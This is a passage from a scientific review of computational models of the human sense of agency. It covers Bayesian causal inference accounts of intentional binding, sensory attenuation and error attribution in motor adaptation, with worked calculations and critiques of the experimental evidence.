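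*r* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*T* / (σⱼ√(2π))] × exp(−*g*² / 2*V*).

If *r* is greater than 1, the observer infers that the action caused the outcome and reports the shifted times. Otherwise, it reports the arrival times.

### One trial

In the voluntary condition of Haggard and colleagues' experiment, the baseline delays were 6 ms for the press and 15 ms for the tone, with noise of 66 and 72 ms. If the press happens at 0 and the tone at 250 ms, the signals therefore arrive on average at 6 and 265. Legaspi and Toyoizumi use an expected delay of 230 ms, a jitter of 10 ms, a window of 250 ms and a prior of 0.9. On this typical trial,

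*g* = 265 − 6 − 230 = 29 ms

*V* = 4,356 + 5,184 + 100 = 9,640

*r* = 9 × 9.97 × 0.957 ≈ 86.

The observer infers causation, and the shifts are

action: 29 × 4,356 / 9,640 ≈ 13 ms later, from 6 to 19 ms

tone: 29 × 5,184 / 9,640 ≈ 16 ms earlier, from 265 to 249 ms.

The interval between the signals was 259 ms and the perceived interval is 230, almost exactly the expected delay.

An *r* of 86 looks like overwhelming evidence that the press caused the tone, but *r* is not the odds of causation. It compares only the single most probable point under each hypothesis, and the causal hypothesis has a tall, narrow peak because it allows so little jitter. To get the odds, we have to add up the probability over all the possible times, which replaces σⱼ in the formula with √*V*. The result is 9 × 1.016 × 0.957 ≈ 8.75, or a probability of 0.90. The prior was already 0.90, so the timing on this trial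 has barely changed the observer's belief. (A longer window *T* would make the same timing count in favour of causation, since it would spread the unrelated pairs more thinly.)

Legaspi and Toyoizumi propose that the sense of agency corresponds to a different quantity, the height of the causal peak after the observer has taken the signals into account. They call it the confidence in the causal estimate:

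*C* = [√*V* / (2πσₐσₒσⱼ)] × P(caused | *τ*ₐ, *τ*ₒ).

The second factor is the 0.90 probability just calculated. The first is larger when the observer can time both events precisely. Confidence is therefore high when the gap is close to the expected delay, the prior is strong and the signals are reliable. On the typical voluntary trial, confidence is 0.000295 per square millisecond. This value depends on the unit of time, so it means little alone, but it can be compared across conditions.

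### How closely the model matches the data

Legaspi and Toyoizumi took the delays and noise from the baseline blocks and varied only the prior across the six conditions in the two experiments, keeping the expected delay and jitter the same. The table compares the observed shifts, in milliseconds, with the average shifts their equations give for these values. Positive numbers mean later.

| Condition | Prior | Action, observed | Action, model | Tone, observed | Tone, model |
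|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary press | 0.9 | +15 | +13 | −46 | −15 |
| Induced twitch | 0.9 | −27 | −26 | +31 | +20 |
| Sham click | 0.1 | −7 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Press, clear tone | 0.9 | +39 | +36 | −51 | −24 |
| Press, medium tone | 0.6 | +31 | +33 | −65 | −26 |
| Press, faint tone | 0.5 | +32 | +33 | −105 | −48 |

The model's action shifts match the observed ones well, apart from the small sham shift. Its tone shifts after presses and twitches are in the right direction but much too small. Changing the prior, the jitter or the expected delay can't fix this, because the model's ratio of action shift to tone shift is always σₐ²/σₒ², which the baseline blocks determine. For voluntary presses that ratio is 0.84, while the observed ratio is 0.33. Legaspi and Toyoizumi rightly call the match qualitative.

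The model's most impressive result is the reversal between presses and twitches, which comes from the late perception of the twitch. People reported twitches 83 ms after they happened, so the signals of twitch and tone arrive only 182 ms apart, compared with 259 ms for a press and tone. Any expected delay between those two values gives binding for presses and repulsion for twitches. Legaspi and Toyoizumi searched within this range and found that 230 ms fitted best, so they chose the value that produces the reversal partly by fitting the data.

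The model's fit to Wolpe and colleagues' experiment depends heavily on letting the prior change. With the prior fixed at 0.9, the model predicts that the perceived time of the press shifts by about 36 ms with the clear tone and 46 ms with the faint one, but the observed shift was smaller with the faint tone. Legaspi and Toyoizumi find it plausible that people believe less in causation when the tone is uncertain, and say that increasing the jitter would have a similar effect. But the three kinds of tone came in random order, so participants couldn't know which to expect before hearing it, and a prior that depends on the tone's loudness is therefore a judgement about the evidence.

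Wolpe and colleagues had already argued that combining the two signals explains the shift of the action but not that of the tone. The tone's shift grew as the tone got fainter, but only because people reported faint tones later when they heard them alone. When the tone followed a press, their errors in timing it were about the same at every loudness. The changes in the two shifts were also uncorrelated across participants. Combining signals should also make estimates more consistent, but the spread of people's judgements of the clear tone rose from 61 to 76 ms when a press preceded it. In Legaspi and Toyoizumi's model, it should fall to about 47 ms. Wolpe and colleagues suggest that the brain prepares for a tone it expects, so the tone reaches awareness sooner.

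Two later experiments, reported in *Temporal binding as multisensory integration*, give stronger evidence that people combine the signals. They varied how precisely people could time both the action and the effect. When the action was hard to time and the effect easy, the perceived time of the action shifted more and that of the effect less, although the difference for the effect was only a descriptive trend in the first experiment. Intention or perceived causality alone would not explain this trade-off, since neither changed between conditions.

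### Twitches and authorship

Legaspi and Toyoizumi give involuntary twitches the same prior as voluntary presses, 0.9. On a typical twitch trial the ratio *r* is about 82, so the observer concludes that the movement caused the tone. The confidence is 0.000259, only about 12% lower than for a voluntary press, mainly because the timing of twitches is noisier. Yet a hand twitch caused by a magnetic pulse isn't an action in the ordinary sense.

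The model therefore covers only the effect of an action. In the earlier product, it estimates the probability that the movement caused the tone, given that the movement occurred, but it has no term for whether the agent made the movement. Legaspi and Toyoizumi say that the model makes no assumption about whether the action was intended, and they treat intentional binding as a special case of binding between causes and effects. But they also propose that the confidence measure captures the sense of agency, and predict that even an unintended movement, such as a twitch, could produce a strong sense of agency if people could time it precisely enough. It seems more natural to say that such a person would be confident that the twitch caused the tone, and equally confident that they hadn't made the twitch.

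Legaspi and Toyoizumi also explain repulsion in nearly the opposite way to Haggard and colleagues. Haggard and colleagues propose that the interval seems longer because the brain rejects a causal link between the events, whereas in the model it seems longer because the observer accepts a causal link and the signals are too close together for it. Asking participants on each trial whether the movement caused the tone would help to separate these accounts, but Haggard and colleagues asked only for clock positions. The sham condition doesn't separate them either, because its signals arrive on average 233 ms apart, which is so close to the expected delay that the model predicts almost no shift whatever the prior. Legaspi and Toyoizumi set that prior to 0.1 by assumption.

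### Tests with other delays

In a second experiment by Haggard and colleagues, twelve students pressed a key and heard a tone 250, 450 or 650 ms later. When the delay was the same throughout a block, the perceived time of the tone shifted earlier by 97, 35 and 11 ms, respectively. With the values from the first experiment, Legaspi and Toyoizumi's equations give shifts of about 15, 75 and 11 ms. The predicted shift peaks at the middle delay because it grows with the delay until the delay is so long that the observer stops inferring causation. If people learned each block's delay and expected it, the model would give a shift of only about 5 ms at every delay. Neither version produces the steady decline observed in the experiment.

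*Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* (Tanaka, 2024) was the first study to fit the model to individual trials. In an online experiment, 76 people pressed a key and heard a tone after 0, 250 or 500 ms, in random order. The important test was the delay of 0. On its own, the press seemed to happen 52 ms too early and the tone 18 ms too late, so at a delay of 0 the signals should have arrived about 70 ms apart. Someone expecting a gap of 230 ms should then have perceived them as further apart. Instead, the perceived interval shrank at all three delays, most of all at 500 ms.

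Tanaka's pooled fit found an expected delay close to zero, which would explain the compression at 0 ms. People seem to assume that their actions take effect at once, even in an experiment where two thirds of the tones come later. Estimates for individuals varied a lot, with a mean of 96 ms in Legaspi and Toyoizumi's version of the model. Tanaka cautions that online testing may have added delays. People who experience only one delay might also come to expect it, which could have happened in Haggard and colleagues' first experiment.

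Tanaka compared twelve models. In eight of them, the observer weighs a causal hypothesis against a non-causal one. These eight differ in whether the expected delay can vary or is fixed at zero, and in how the observer uses the two hypotheses. One of these eight best described 56 of the 76 participants. A simpler rule, which merges the events whenever they are close enough, was best for five. Models that always combine the signals were best for nobody, and they fit the pooled data worse than a model that assumes no binding.

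A more mundane explanation best fitted the remaining 15 participants, which is that they sometimes reported the wrong event. If people asked for the time of the press occasionally give the time of the tone, they will appear to show binding on average. This "false-report" model also fitted the pooled data best, with mistakes on about 4% of trials. When Tanaka excluded those 15 people, as planned in advance, the two best models were ones in which the observer chooses between the hypotheses by probability matching. They beat the next-best models by only about 10 points on a scale that penalises extra parameters. The exclusion removed the people whose data most favoured the false-report model, so that model was bound to do worse afterwards.

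The estimated prior also depended strongly on the decision rule. It was about 0.20 when the observer compared peaks, as in Legaspi and Toyoizumi's model, and about 0.70 when the observer first worked out the probability of causation. In the trial above, comparing peaks inflated the odds of causation almost tenfold, and a prior of 0.70 corresponds to odds about nine times those of 0.20. The rule therefore probably explains much of the difference between the two estimates, so neither directly measures what people believe.

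### Prediction and reconstruction

The model's observer judges the time of the press only after the tone has arrived. But some of the shift might come from the brain predicting the tone when it issues the command to press. Moore and Haggard (2008), in *Awareness of action*, separated these two effects by making the tone uncertain. A key press produced a tone on 75% of trials in one condition and 50% in the other.

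*Intentional Binding and the Sense of Agency* (Moore and Obhi, 2012) explains the reasoning. On trials without a tone, people still judged the press to be later in the 75% condition than in the 50% condition, so the shift must have come from expecting a tone. In the 50% condition, people judged the press to be later when a tone followed than when none did. They couldn't know beforehand which trials would have a tone, so the tone must have changed their judgement of an action they had already made. The shift from prediction appeared only if the previous trial had produced a tone, which suggests that people were continually updating their expectations.

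Legaspi and Toyoizumi's equations cover only the second effect. Without a tone there is no *τ*ₒ, so *g* has no value and the perceived time of the press can't shift. When discussing schizophrenia, they suggest adding the probability of an outcome in future work. Patients tend to show stronger binding than healthy volunteers, and the shift in the perceived time of their actions depends on whether a tone occurs but not on how probable it was. Legaspi and Toyoizumi attribute this to an abnormally strong prior that patients can't easily adjust.

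Other experiments suggest that the motor system contributes to prediction. Moore and Obhi describe one by Engbert and Wohlschläger in which people perceived their presses as happening later when a tone was likely (80%) than when it was unlikely (20%). Passive movements did not show this shift. In an experiment by Moore, Wegner and Haggard, people heard a high or low tone before moving and another afterwards. Binding was stronger when the two tones matched, and matching had a larger effect when the movement was passive. Inference after the outcome therefore seems to matter most when the brain has no motor prediction to use.

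### Gains and losses

Whether an outcome is good or bad also affects binding. Takahata, Takahashi and colleagues (2012), in *It's Not My Fault*, taught participants that three tones meant winning 500 yen, losing 500 yen or no change. The participants then played a slot game in which each key press triggered one of the tones after 250 ms, and they used a clock to judge when the press or the tone occurred. The 22 people whose data were analysed showed binding after all three outcomes, but it was weaker after losses than after gains or neutral outcomes, which didn't differ from each other.

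The tones came in random order with almost equal probability, so participants could not predict a loss when they pressed the key. But the perceived time of the press shifted less after a loss than after a gain, so the judgement changed after the outcome. Takahata and colleagues connect this with self-serving bias, the tendency to blame bad events on outside causes.

Legaspi and Toyoizumi's model has no term for the value of an outcome. One could add it by making losses less probable when one's own action is the cause than when something else is. By Bayes' rule, someone who believed this would be right to doubt that they had caused a loss. But in the experiment, losses were just as common when the computer delivered the tone without a press. An observer who had learned these frequencies would have no reason to treat a loss as evidence of an external cause. So if the reduced binding does reflect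 a causal judgement, that judgement is biased.

### Whether binding measures agency

*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 75 published studies, provides the largest body of evidence for using binding to measure the sense of agency. The perceived time of the action shifted modestly toward the outcome, while the perceived time of the outcome shifted strongly toward the action. Both shifts were larger for more voluntary actions. The outcome's shift also depended on which sense perceived the outcome, whether it was good or bad, and how long after the action it occurred. The effect of voluntariness supports a role for volition, but the differences between the two shifts are hard to reconcile with any model that explains both with one mechanism.

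Some recent experiments find no effect of volition. Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026), in *The sense of agency in near and far space*, reanalysed a virtual-reality experiment in which participants pressed a button to light a bulb, had an experimenter press their finger down on it, or watched an unlit bulb appear and then turn on. A cue made the press or the bulb's appearance similarly predictable in each case. Participants then directly estimated the interval between that first event and the bulb lighting. Their estimates were the same for active and passive presses, with Bayes factors of 0.11 for near bulbs and 0.27 for far ones, so the data were about nine and four times as likely if there was no difference. Participants judged the interval to be shorter after either kind of press than after the bulb appeared on its own.

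A causal account would predict that result, since a passive press turns on the light just as reliably as an active one. The result doesn't overturn the meta-analysis by Zhao and colleagues, which combined studies that measured the shifts of actions and outcomes separately. Kong and colleagues' participants estimated whole intervals, and the cue may have removed a difference in predictability that earlier experiments left in place. Another virtual-reality experiment from 2026, *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, found more compression for passive movements than for active ones at delays of 400 and 600 ms. It concludes that participants had no implicit sense of agency, but this follows only if binding measures agency.

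Binding agrees only sometimes with other measures of agency, which is a reason to doubt that it measures agency. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, reproduced both binding and sensory attenuation in the same people, and found that neither correlated with the other or with people's own ratings of agency. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) studied people who shared control with another person or a computer. Binding was largely the same with both partners, which the paper attributes to predictability. In pairs of people, those who took the lead reported more agency and showed stronger binding. This connection disappeared with the computer partner, which dominated the task.

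Toida (2026), in *Forced Yet Free*, argues that binding concerns the link between an action and its outcome, which is separate from whether a choice feels like one's own. A magician can steer a spectator towards a particular card while the spectator feels they chose it freely. The experiments Toida reviews disagree on whether choice affects binding. In one, having more options strengthened binding, but in another, freedom to choose changed people's ratings of agency without changing binding.

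## Comparing sensations with what the motor command predicts

Someone who knows what their action normally produces can check the content of an outcome as well as its timing. A tone may follow a key press after the usual delay but have the wrong pitch. They can also check the direction of a movement or how a surface feels under a moving finger. The comparator model relies on this check, and much of its support comes from sensory attenuation, in which sensations produced by one's own movement feel weaker or evoke a smaller neural response. This is one reason people can't tickle themselves. *Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena* (Kilteni and Ehrsson, 2022) cites earlier work that found attenuation of touch in 315 of 322 people.

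The usual explanation is cancellation, as for eye movements: only what remains after subtracting the forward model's prediction gets full processing.

### Problems for a pure comparator

Subtracting the predicted sensation from the actual one leaves zero when the two match exactly. It also leaves zero when someone sits still in a silent room, predicting and sensing nothing. The difference therefore can't explain why a person feels they caused something in the first case but not in the second. People also often act in order to experience the result, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that predicted sensations are cancelled. A pianist, for example, hears the chord she plays even though she predicted it.

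One reply is that the comparison is only the first stage. According to *The Forward Model*, a review of the cerebellum's role in movement and agency, the comparator supports a low-level feeling of agency, and regions in the prefrontal cortex combine its output with context and beliefs to form a judgement. This helps explain the judgement, but the low-level feeling still has to arise from a prediction error of zero.

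Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, raise two further problems. People become less sensitive to touches that an experimenter applies to a moving limb. The motor command doesn't cause these touches, so a forward model has no basis for predicting them. Attenuation can also begin up to 400 ms before a movement, when the movement has not yet produced any sensation to cancel.

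Kilteni and Ehrsson reply that these objections mix up the effect of triggering a touch oneself with the effect of moving the limb being touched. They had 24 people compare the strength of two taps on the left index finger. Either a motor delivered the first tap unprompted, or the participant triggered it by tapping a sensor with the right hand. The left arm was either still or moving. On a still arm, self-triggered taps of 2 newtons felt about 0.25 newtons weaker than external ones, and people compared them just as precisely. Moving the left arm made people less precise about both kinds of tap, but made external taps feel only about 0.08 newtons weaker. The two effects added together without interacting.

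Kilteni and Ehrsson call the first effect attenuation and the second gating. Gating also occurs when a device moves the limb, and gating is the effect that begins well before a movement. On this view, the effect on external touches and the early onset don't count against a forward model of attenuation, because both belong to gating.

Others think the motor plan plays a role in gating too. *The role of visual processing on tactile suppression* describes an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of the brain delayed a planned movement. People were less sensitive to electrical stimuli on the limb even while it remained still, presumably because the plan already existed. A role for the plan would explain why suppression starts early, but not how a plan to move could predict an experimenter's touch.

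A more recent objection is that people compare feedback with their goal, not with the motor prediction. Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, asked people to hit a target with an invisible cursor, using a pen hidden from view. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but the colour was sometimes false. People reported feeling more responsible when the target turned green, whether or not their movement had been accurate. If agency depended on the motor prediction, people who missed should have felt more responsible for a red target than for a green one. In the first experiment, the data favoured the goal-based model by a factor of more than 10¹¹⁶.

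That factor compares only two models, and the test assumes that people could feel the difference between a hit near the target's edge and a near miss. Schreiner and colleagues widened the near-miss zone in a second experiment and reached the same conclusion. But people may also claim more responsibility for success than for failure, as the weaker binding after monetary losses suggested.

### Adding a variable for the cause

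A causal inference model keeps the comparison but has the brain use the result to infer the sensation's cause. The cause is a hidden variable, meaning that the observer can't sense it directly. In the simplest version, it is either internal (one's own movement) or external. A third value, none, covers moments with no sensation.

A match is now evidence for an internal cause, and the closer the match, the higher the probability of that cause. The still person in the silent room gets a different answer from the pianist because "none" explains silence better than "internal" does. The observer may also mistakenly attribute an experimenter's touch to the movement if the touch happens to resemble what the movement should feel like.

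*Did I do it?* (Beck, Wilke and colleagues, 2011) presents an early version, introduced with the example of an archer whose arrow misses the bullseye. If the archer aimed badly, the flight they see is good evidence about the shot, and they should combine it with how the shot felt. If a gust of wind blew the arrow off course, they should rely on how the shot felt and not adjust their aim. The archer certainly fired the arrow, so the doubt is about whether their action caused the miss, not about who acted.

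The model has a variable called "agency" that is 1 if the person's movement caused what they see and 0 if something else did. Let *m* be the direction of the movement, *v* the direction the person sees, and *p* the own-action prior. Under self-causation, *v* should fall near *m*, with a variance σ₁² that combines noise in movement and vision. Otherwise *v* comes from a broad distribution with mean *m*₀ and variance σ₀². Bayes' rule gives

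P(self | *v*) = *p* N(*v*; *m*, σ₁²) / [*p* N(*v*; *m*, σ₁²) + (1 − *p*) N(*v*; *m*₀, σ₀²)].

For example, if *p* = 0.5, σ₁ = 10 degrees, σ₀ = 40 degrees and *m*₀ = *m*, the probability of self-causation is 0.80 when the seen direction matches the movement exactly, 0.76 at an offset of 7 degrees, 0.61 at 14, 0.09 at 28 and almost zero at 56.

Beck and colleagues used these same offsets with six people. Each participant made fast pointing movements with a hidden hand, then saw a marker that showed either the true direction or a rotated one. Participants reported which way they had pointed and rated, on a five-point scale, whether they had caused the direction they saw. When the offset was small, the direction they reported shifted towards the marker, but when it was large, the marker had no influence.

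The researchers estimated the parameters from the reported directions alone and used them to predict the agency ratings, which is a harder test than fitting the ratings directly. A score based on squared error ranged from 73% to 97%. However, for five of the six people, the model predicted that they would attribute a wider range of offsets to themselves than they did. In the three worst cases, the predicted range was 1.66 to 1.87 times as wide as the range in their ratings, so the poster's conclusion that the model "correctly predicted" agency is somewhat overstated.

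### Feeling a vibration while stroking a surface

Beck and colleagues' model makes one judgement per movement. *Modelling sensory attenuation as Bayesian causal inference across two datasets* (Eckert, Fuehrer and colleagues, 2025) lets the cause change from moment to moment. Its first dataset came from an experiment by Fuehrer and colleagues. In that experiment, 32 people stroked a ridged surface with the right index finger at a target speed of 203 mm per second. At that speed, ridges 5.08 mm apart make the finger vibrate at 40 Hz, and ridges 0.85 mm apart at about 240 Hz. Before the finger reached the ridges, a small device attached to the finger could deliver a 100 ms vibration, called the probe, at 40 or 240 Hz. Participants said afterwards whether they had felt the probe.

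The probe was congruent if its frequency matched the one the ridges would produce, and incongruent otherwise. People missed more probes while moving than at rest, and more congruent probes than incongruent ones, according to the summary in *Bayesian Causal Inference Underlies Sensory Attenuation in Tactile Perception* (Eckert, Fuehrer and colleagues, 2023).

The model divides half a second into 50 steps of 10 ms. Each step *t* has a hidden cause *c*ₜ (internal, external or none) and an observed frequency *o*ₜ. Each cause depends only on the one before it, which makes the sequence a Markov chain:

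P(all causes and observations) = P(*c*₁) P(*o*₁ | *c*₁) × ∏ P(*c*ₜ | *c*ₜ₋₁) P(*o*ₜ | *c*ₜ), for *t* from 2 to 50.

The likelihoods P(*o*ₜ | *c*ₜ) rest on three assumptions. If there is no cause, the frequency should be near zero. If the cause is external, every frequency is equally probable. If the cause is internal, the frequency is normally distributed around the value the movement should produce on this surface, with a standard deviation σ that combines motor and sensory noise.

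The model detects a probe if "external" is more probable than both "internal" and "none" when the probe occurs. A miss therefore means the observer has mistaken the device's vibration for the feel of the surface.

The average fitted values show how this works. The model's frequency scale runs from 0 to 100 in place of the real frequencies, and σ averaged 20.61. An external cause gives each frequency a probability of about 1/101, or 0.0099, while an internal cause gives a perfectly matching frequency about 0.0194. The chain moves from "none" to "internal" with probability 0.26 and to "external" with probability 0.17. At the first step of a congruent probe, the odds are therefore

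internal : external = (0.26 × 0.0194) : (0.17 × 0.0099) ≈ 3 : 1.

When a probe is 40 units from the prediction, the internal likelihood falls to about 0.0029, and the odds become about 2.2 to 1 in favour of an external cause. Later steps add to the evidence.

With parameters fitted to each person, the model closely matched how often people detected incongruent probe vibrations, but it predicted significantly fewer detections of congruent ones than people made. People miss congruent vibrations only slightly more often than incongruent ones, and the model overestimates this difference.

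Eckert and colleagues compared the causal model with two benchmarks. The "bias-only" model assumes that each person has a habitual way of responding, regardless of the type of trial, and the "uniform" model gives each cause a probability of one third. They compared the models by log evidence, which measures how well a model accounts for the data after allowing for its flexibility. The causal model beat the bias-only model by an average of 1.20 per person, a factor of about 3.3, or 4.9 × 10¹⁶ across 32 people. The bias-only model beat the uniform one by 28.54, so including a person's response habits improved the log evidence far more than adding causal inference did.

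### Spotting a delay in a video of one's hand

The second dataset comes from *Seeing your own or someone else's hand moving* (Uhlmann, Pazen and colleagues, 2020), in which 23 people held a handle that moved to the right and back. In active trials they moved it themselves, and in passive trials air pressure moved it. They couldn't see their hand directly, but watched a video of it delayed by 0, 83, 167, 250, 333 or 417 ms (plus a constant 43 ms from the equipment), and said whether they noticed a delay. In half the trials the video showed someone else's hand, which followed the participant's movement. This made no significant difference to the thresholds, so Eckert and colleagues combined the own-hand and other-hand trials.

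Delays had to reach 229 ms for people to notice them half the time in active trials, but only 183 ms in passive trials. Uhlmann and colleagues explain this by cancellation, arguing that if the brain suppresses both the feeling and the sight of an active movement, it has less to compare. Studies using button presses and brief outcomes have instead found better detection in active trials. Uhlmann and colleagues suggest that suppression may matter most when movement and feedback continue together.

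Here the hidden variable is whether the felt and seen movements share a cause, as in the model for flashes and beeps. In the common-cause version, one chain of 80 steps represents the handle's position, left or right, and produces both what the person feels and what they see. In the separate-cause version, each sense has its own chain. The observer calculates the probability of the whole sequence of signals under each version, and reports a delay when separate causes are more probable.

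A simplified calculation shows why short delays go unnoticed. Suppose each sense reports the correct position with probability λ, and both versions use the same probabilities for changes of position. With a delay of *d* steps, sight and touch disagree for *d* steps on the way out and *d* on the way back. A single chain must treat these 2*d* disagreements as sensory errors. Two chains avoid the errors but must account for a second sequence of positions, which has some low probability *Q*. Considering only the likeliest sequences and equal priors,

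log odds of a common cause ≈ ln(1/*Q*) − 2*d* ln(λ / (1 − λ)).

The first term favours a common cause and doesn't depend on the delay. The second term counts against a common cause and grows with the delay until it outweighs the first. With noisier senses (a λ closer to one half), this happens at a longer delay.

The causal model beat the bias-only model by 18.82 log units per person in active trials and 21.07 in passive ones. But the bias-only model ignores the length of the delay, so almost any model in which longer delays are easier to notice should beat it. Eckert and colleagues also tested models that always assume a common cause or always assume separate ones. Both did worse than the bias-only model by 100 log units or more, which is unsurprising because neither lets the answer change with the delay. A better comparison would be an ordinary S-shaped curve that relates delay to detection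 without any causal hypotheses.

The model also reproduced the higher threshold in active trials, but only after Eckert and colleagues fitted active and passive trials separately. Its structure does not imply that moving one's own hand should make delays harder to notice. Inferring a common cause in this task is also different from inferring agency. In passive trials, people could infer that the felt and seen movements were the same movement while knowing that air pressure had produced it. In active trials with a delay, they had still caused the movement in the video.

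### Cancellation, active inference or causal inference

These fits can't show which account of attenuation is right, because Eckert and colleagues didn't fit a cancellation or active-inference model to the same data. The accounts also overlap. Like the cancellation account, the causal model needs a forward model, which supplies the frequency expected from an internal cause. The two differ mainly in what the brain does with that prediction.

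The evidence for cancellation is strongest for self-touch. Kilteni and Ehrsson's participants felt their own tap as weaker on a hand that was not moving, but perceived it no less precisely. Other experiments they review found no attenuation for predictable touches when the person did not move, and much less when the touch came 100 ms late. Bays, Flanagan and Wolpert (2006), in *Attenuation of Self-Generated Tactile Sensations Is Predictive, not Postdictive*, found attenuation even when one finger unexpectedly failed to touch the other, which suggests that the brain doesn't wait to judge whether it caused a touch before attenuating it. A causal model with a strong prior for own action might reproduce this result, but neither of Eckert and colleagues' datasets measures how strong a self-produced touch feels. The stroking data concern external touches on a moving finger, which Kilteni and Ehrsson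 would class as gating.

Active inference offers a reason why the brain suppresses sensation. On this theory, the brain moves a limb by predicting how the movement will feel, and reflexes then make the prediction come true. Signals from the still limb contradict the prediction, so the brain has to give them less weight or the limb will not move. When Brown and colleagues weakened this suppression in a simulation, the movement largely failed. The theory explains why suppression also affects external touches and why it might start early. It has more trouble explaining suppression of self-touch on a resting hand, which the brain isn't trying to move and where Kilteni and Ehrsson found no loss of precision. The theory doesn't exclude causal inference, since Brown and colleagues' simulated brain also infers internal and external causes. Lower sensory precision could also explain the active trials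 in the video experiment, since it would reduce λ.

The difference between congruent and incongruent probes is the most useful evidence for causal inference. People miss more of the vibrations that resemble the surface they are about to touch, which a general loss of sensitivity in the moving finger would not explain. Cancellation could explain it if the brain begins subtracting the expected vibration before contact. Gating also depends on factors other than prediction. *How visuomotor predictability and task demands affect tactile sensitivity* reports that people became less sensitive to touch when they could not plan their movement, and that sensitivity fell as the task became more demanding.

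An experiment could distinguish causal inference from cancellation by changing how often the device vibrates while keeping the movements and surfaces the same. If external vibrations become common, a causal observer should attribute fewer of them to its own movement, whereas cancellation would subtract the same amount as before. Participants would have to judge how strong each vibration felt rather than whether they felt one, because people who expect more vibrations are also more willing to report one.

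## Deciding which errors and rewards to learn from

In the experiments so far, a judgement about causes changed what people perceived or reported. It should also change what they do next. Someone who reaches for a light switch and misses may have an unsteady hand, a tired arm or a heavy new watch. They should adjust their next reach to allow for the tired arm or the watch, but not for the unsteadiness, because the next wobble will probably go in a different direction.

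Correcting for random errors makes performance worse. Suppose a person shifts their aim after each reach by a fraction *B* of the error they just made. If the error has a lasting cause, a fraction (1 − *B*)ⁿ of it remains after *n* reaches, which for *B* = 0.6 is only 6% after three. But if the errors are pure noise εₙ with variance σ², each correction pushes the aim *a*ₙ away from the target:

*a*ₙ₊₁ = *a*ₙ − *B*(*a*ₙ + εₙ).

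The variance of the aim settles at *B*σ²/(2 − *B*), and the variance of the errors settles at 2σ²/(2 − *B*). With *B* = 0.6, the typical error is about 20% larger than if the person had not adjusted their aim.

### Discounting large errors

In traditional models of motor adaptation, the process by which people adjust their movements after errors, people correct a fixed fraction of every error. Wei and Körding (2009), in *Relevance of error*, proposed that the fraction depends on the probability that the error is relevant to the movement. As in Beck and colleagues' pointing task, a cursor near the hidden hand's path probably reflects the movement, while one 40 degrees away probably doesn't.

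Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual error based on Bayesian cue combination drives implicit motor adaptation*, give a simple form of this model. Let *x* be the angle between the cursor and the target. Leaving out forgetting between trials, the next reach changes by

−*B* *p*(*x*) *x*, where *p*(*x*) = *S* N(*x*; 0, σ²) / (N(*x*; 0, σ²) + *C*).

Here σ is the combined noise of vision and proprioception (the sense of where one's limbs are), *S* is a scaling factor, and *C* represents irrelevant cursor positions, which are equally probable everywhere. This example uses round numbers for illustration, with σ = 10 degrees, *S* = 1, *B* = 0.2 and *C* equal to one tenth of the normal curve's peak.

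| Error | Probability of relevance | Correction on the next reach |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.90 | 0.9° |
| 10° | 0.86 | 1.7° |
| 20° | 0.58 | 2.3° |
| 30° | 0.10 | 0.6° |
| 40° | 0.003 | 0.03° |

The correction grows with the error, peaks and then falls almost to zero. A model with a fixed fraction would give a straight line.

Learning from large errors could appear weaker for another reason. *The Binding of Learning to Action in Motor Adaptation* argues that people attach what they learn to the movement they made, whereas earlier studies measured learning in the direction of the planned movement. These directions are further apart when errors are large, so those studies would miss more of the learning even if people learned equally well from errors of every size.

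### Blaming the body or the world

The source of an error also determines which other movements need correcting. *Estimating the sources of motor errors for adaptation and generalization* (Berniker and Körding, 2008) gives the example of a stone, thrown with the right arm, that lands short of where the thrower expected. If the stone is heavier than it looked, the thrower should use more effort to throw it with either arm, but should not change movements made without the stone. If the right arm is weak, the thrower should adjust every movement of that arm but not those of the left.

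Their model estimates 13 properties of the arm and the outside world, and updates the most uncertain ones most. A two-property version shows the principle. Suppose an error is the sum of a fault in the body and a disturbance in the world, and that the person's uncertainty about the world is α times their uncertainty about the body, measured as standard deviations. Bayes' rule then assigns the world a share of

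α² / (1 + α²).

Berniker and Körding set α to 0.4, which in this version attributes 14% of the error to the world and the rest to the body. Only the 14% should carry over to the other arm.

The full model was compared with published experiments. In one, people learned to reach while a robot pushed their hand sideways, then switched arms. They already compensated a little if the robot pushed in the same direction as before, but did worse than beginners if it pushed in the opposite direction. The model reproduces both results because it carries a weak expectation of the first push over to the second arm.

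Learning also tends to transfer from the dominant arm to the other arm, but not in the other direction. Berniker and Körding explain this by assuming that people are less sure of their weaker arm and so attribute more of their errors to it. They set α to 0.1 for that arm, and the world's share in the two-property version drops to 1%.

In another experiment, people reached inside a rotating room. The model's paths differed from theirs by 3.8 mm (root mean square), compared with 16.7 mm when it attributed errors only to the body and 10.0 mm when it attributed them only to the world. With a weight strapped to the arm, the model did only slightly better than the world-only version (16.5 mm against 17.3 mm). Berniker and Körding chose α to fit these experiments, and they simulated a room that turned five times as fast as the real one and a weight five times as heavy. The results support the general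 idea of dividing errors between body and world more than any particular division.

A person who attributes an error to the world must also decide when to apply what they learned from it. Berniker and Körding (2011), in *Estimating the Relevance of World Disturbances to Explain Savings*, point out that the weight of a coffee cup matters only while someone is holding it, unlike the weight of their arm, which always matters. Their later model therefore estimates the probability that a world disturbance is currently present. When this probability is low, the model stores its estimate of the disturbance and stops updating it. The model compares what the person sees with what their body alone would have produced, so it can still detect the disturbance after the person has learned to cancel it. This would explain why people relearn an old disturbance faster than they first learned it, though the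 evidence is again a simulation with hand-tuned parameters.

### Recalibrating one's own predictions

If people learn only from the part of an error that they attribute to themselves, the size of that part should predict how much they learn. In *Sensorimotor Recalibration Depends on Attribution of Sensory Prediction Errors to Internal Causes*, Wilke, Synofzik and Lindner (2013) tested this with 11 people who pointed with a hidden hand in directions they chose. On alternate trials they saw a disc that followed the fingertip, either accurately or rotated by 5, 10, 20 or 40 degrees, and on the rest they saw no disc. After every movement they used a trackball to show which way they thought they had pointed.

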